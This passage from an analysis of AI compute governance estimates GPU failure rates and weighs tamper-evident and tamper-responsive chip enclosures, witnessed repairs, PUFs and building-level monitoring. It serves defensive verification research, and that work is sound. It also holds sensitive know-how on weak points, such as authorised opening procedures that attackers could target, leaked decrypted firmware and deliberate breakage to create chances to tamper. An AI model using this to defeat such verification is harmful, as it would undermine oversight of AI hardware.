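Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report newer data from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which would be about 0.10 per GPU per year if each server held eight GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs they give one failure every 18 minutes, or 0.29 per GPU per year. The gap would be smaller if the servers held fewer than eight GPUs.

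Many of these interruptions would not require anyone to open a tray. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, about 55 percent involved parts inside the server, mainly the GPUs, their memory, and devices on the server's internal data links. The rest included software bugs, reboots and network cables. The share that would require opening a tray is probably below 55 percent, because a reset or a firmware update can fix some hardware faults.

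In data from Lablup, a South Korean software company, a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs had 17 failures in 55 days, or 0.22 per GPU per year. For 10 of them, the listed remedy was a reset, reboot or restart. If the other seven had all required opening a server, the rate of openings would be 0.09 per GPU per year. The sample is small, and some GPUs that recover after a reset may later need replacement.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a monthly hardware failure rate of 2 to 5 percent in IBM's AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentage refers to servers with eight GPUs, that is 0.03 to 0.075 failures per GPU per year.

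| Source of the rate | Per GPU per year | 4-GPU tray | 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, all interruptions | 0.17 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs, all interruptions | 0.10 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs, all failures | 0.29 | 1.2 | 21 |
| Lablup, all failures | 0.22 | 0.9 | 16 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs, parts inside the server | 0.06 | 0.2 | 4 |
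| Lablup, failures without a listed reset or restart | 0.09 | 0.4 | 7 |
| IBM, hardware failures | 0.03–0.075 | 0.1–0.3 | 2–5 |

The last three rows better indicate how often technicians would have to open an enclosure. They imply that a tray would need opening about once every three to eight years, so a sealed tray might stay closed for much of its working life. A rack would need opening about two to seven times a year. Both estimates assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, although a rack also contains switches and other equipment that can fail.

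In Meta's data, only 3 of 678 interruptions came from cooling systems, thermal interfaces or their sensors. However, the data cover a single training job and leave out problems that technicians fixed before they caused an interruption. Thermal interface material also degrades over years, so older machines could need more such repairs.

### Spare GPUs, replacement trays and witnessed repair

An operator could install spare GPUs from the start and leave failed ones inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think this would work better in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where a dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

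At 0.06 failures per GPU per year, about 15 of a rack's 72 GPUs would be out of service after four years if nobody replaced them, and the rack would lose about 11 percent of its capacity on average over that period. The range in the last three rows of the table gives an average loss of 6 to 16 percent, which is more than Petrie and Aarne expect developers to tolerate for regulation but less than the 20 percent for high-level support. The training software must also keep running when GPUs fail. Salpekar and colleagues describe a method in which one group of GPUs can drop out and restart while the others continue.

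The operator could also replace the whole sealed tray and send the faulty one to an authorised repair center. This is fairly practical with Rubin's tray, which disconnects from the coolant without tools and has almost no internal cables. Chu and colleagues report Nvidia's claim that a tray takes 5 minutes to assemble, down from 2 hours.

The operator would need spare trays during repairs. If each repair took a month, 1 to 3 percent of all trays would be away at any time, rising to 3 to 9 percent if it took three months. Delays are likely, since *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a training system for new accelerators, found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time. Where Nvidia is not allowed to service its chips, as with the GPUs that independent shops repair in China, there might be no repair center that all parties trust.

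A tamper response that permanently disabled every GPU in the tray would be much more expensive, because opening the tray to replace one GPU would destroy the three that still worked. At 0.1 to 0.4 openings per tray per year, an operator could lose roughly 9 to 28 percent of its GPUs a year. The enclosure would therefore need an authorised opening procedure, which attackers could target, as they could have targeted the one that IBM removed from its sealed cards.

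A physically unclonable function (PUF) would be a gentler alternative. It derives a secret key from small physical irregularities in the mesh in the wall. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh and so destroys the key, but leaves the chips intact. A PUF also needs no battery, and after a repair, inspectors could approve a new mesh and register its new key. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks. A PUF is also a weak way to keep an attacker from using the chip, because the chip would have to depend on something that only the key can decrypt, such as its firmware, and a single leaked copy of the decrypted firmware could unlock every device.

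The radio sensor has a similar advantage, because technicians can open the case, make the repair and record a new reference, whereas cutting a mesh ruins it. Whoever records the reference must be trustworthy, because a reference from a tampered machine would make the tampering look normal.

In either case, inspectors could watch the repair. A data center with 100,000 GPUs in trays of four would have about 8 to 25 openings a day. If each took two hours and needed two witnesses, the work would occupy roughly 4 to 13 people on eight-hour shifts, a small expense for a site with billions of dollars of GPUs. It would be harder to ensure that the witnesses could recognise a tampered part and that the operator did not break components on purpose to create opportunities to tamper.

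Fewer repairs would also help. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, though not every exclusion meant a hardware fault. If faults are as concentrated in other clusters, running each tray at full load for several weeks before sealing it could identify some of the most fault-prone trays. Designers could also put the solid-state drives outside the enclosure, so that technicians could replace them without opening it.

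### Prototypes and funding proposals

Public work on flexHEG enclosures has mostly dealt with individual parts. The two radio systems detect tampering. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes a prototype for responding to it, funded partly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which physically destroys a GPU from inside a modified heatsink. Tests on hardware that included an older Nvidia GPU had mixed results, depending on the arrangement. The prototype still needs safety certification and a reliable tamper sensor. That sensor would have to be far more dependable than the radio prototypes, because a false alarm would destroy the GPU and could endanger a technician.

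Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a tamper-evident enclosure that manufacturers could add to existing data centers within one to three years. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. The project would begin with a study of how data centers maintain their machines and ideally end with an independent team trying to defeat the seal. They give tamper resistance, which makes physical access harder, a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models. Work on tamper-responsive enclosures that could withstand attacks by a state might become a separate project if promising approaches emerge.

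IFP, an American think tank, has called for a larger, publicly backed programme costing about $30 million over three years. It would produce a prototype with a processor for checking rules and an enclosure that disables the chip after tampering. Industry would then help adapt the design to practical constraints, including maintenance procedures. Given the failure rates above, it might be better to settle those procedures earlier, because they affect how large the enclosure should be and whether it can have a destructive response.

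### Guarding the building instead

The boundary can also be the building. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining the security features of chips with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access and entry controls that outsiders can verify. The coolant then crosses the boundary at the building's wall, and the seal does not raise the chip's temperature.

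*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further in this direction. It assumes that nobody will soon be able to guarantee that a seal resists a highly capable state. The proposed system therefore relies on guards, cameras and other sensors, with seals as an additional layer that inspectors check at random. Monitors would continuously record who enters the data center and which devices they handle, including during maintenance. Devices on the network cables would record evidence of what the accelerators compute, so the accelerators would need no modification.

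Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should also take only weeks or months to install. These targets are plausible for cooling and maintenance, because technicians could keep using ordinary cold plates and replace parts under observation. The cost of guards and inspectors would depend more on the number of sites than on the number of chips, so the approach suits a few large data centers better than many small ones.

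Like a tamper-evident seal, it cannot stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught and expels the inspectors. Guards also cannot protect a chip that smugglers divert before it arrives. In both cases, the protection would have to travel with the chip.
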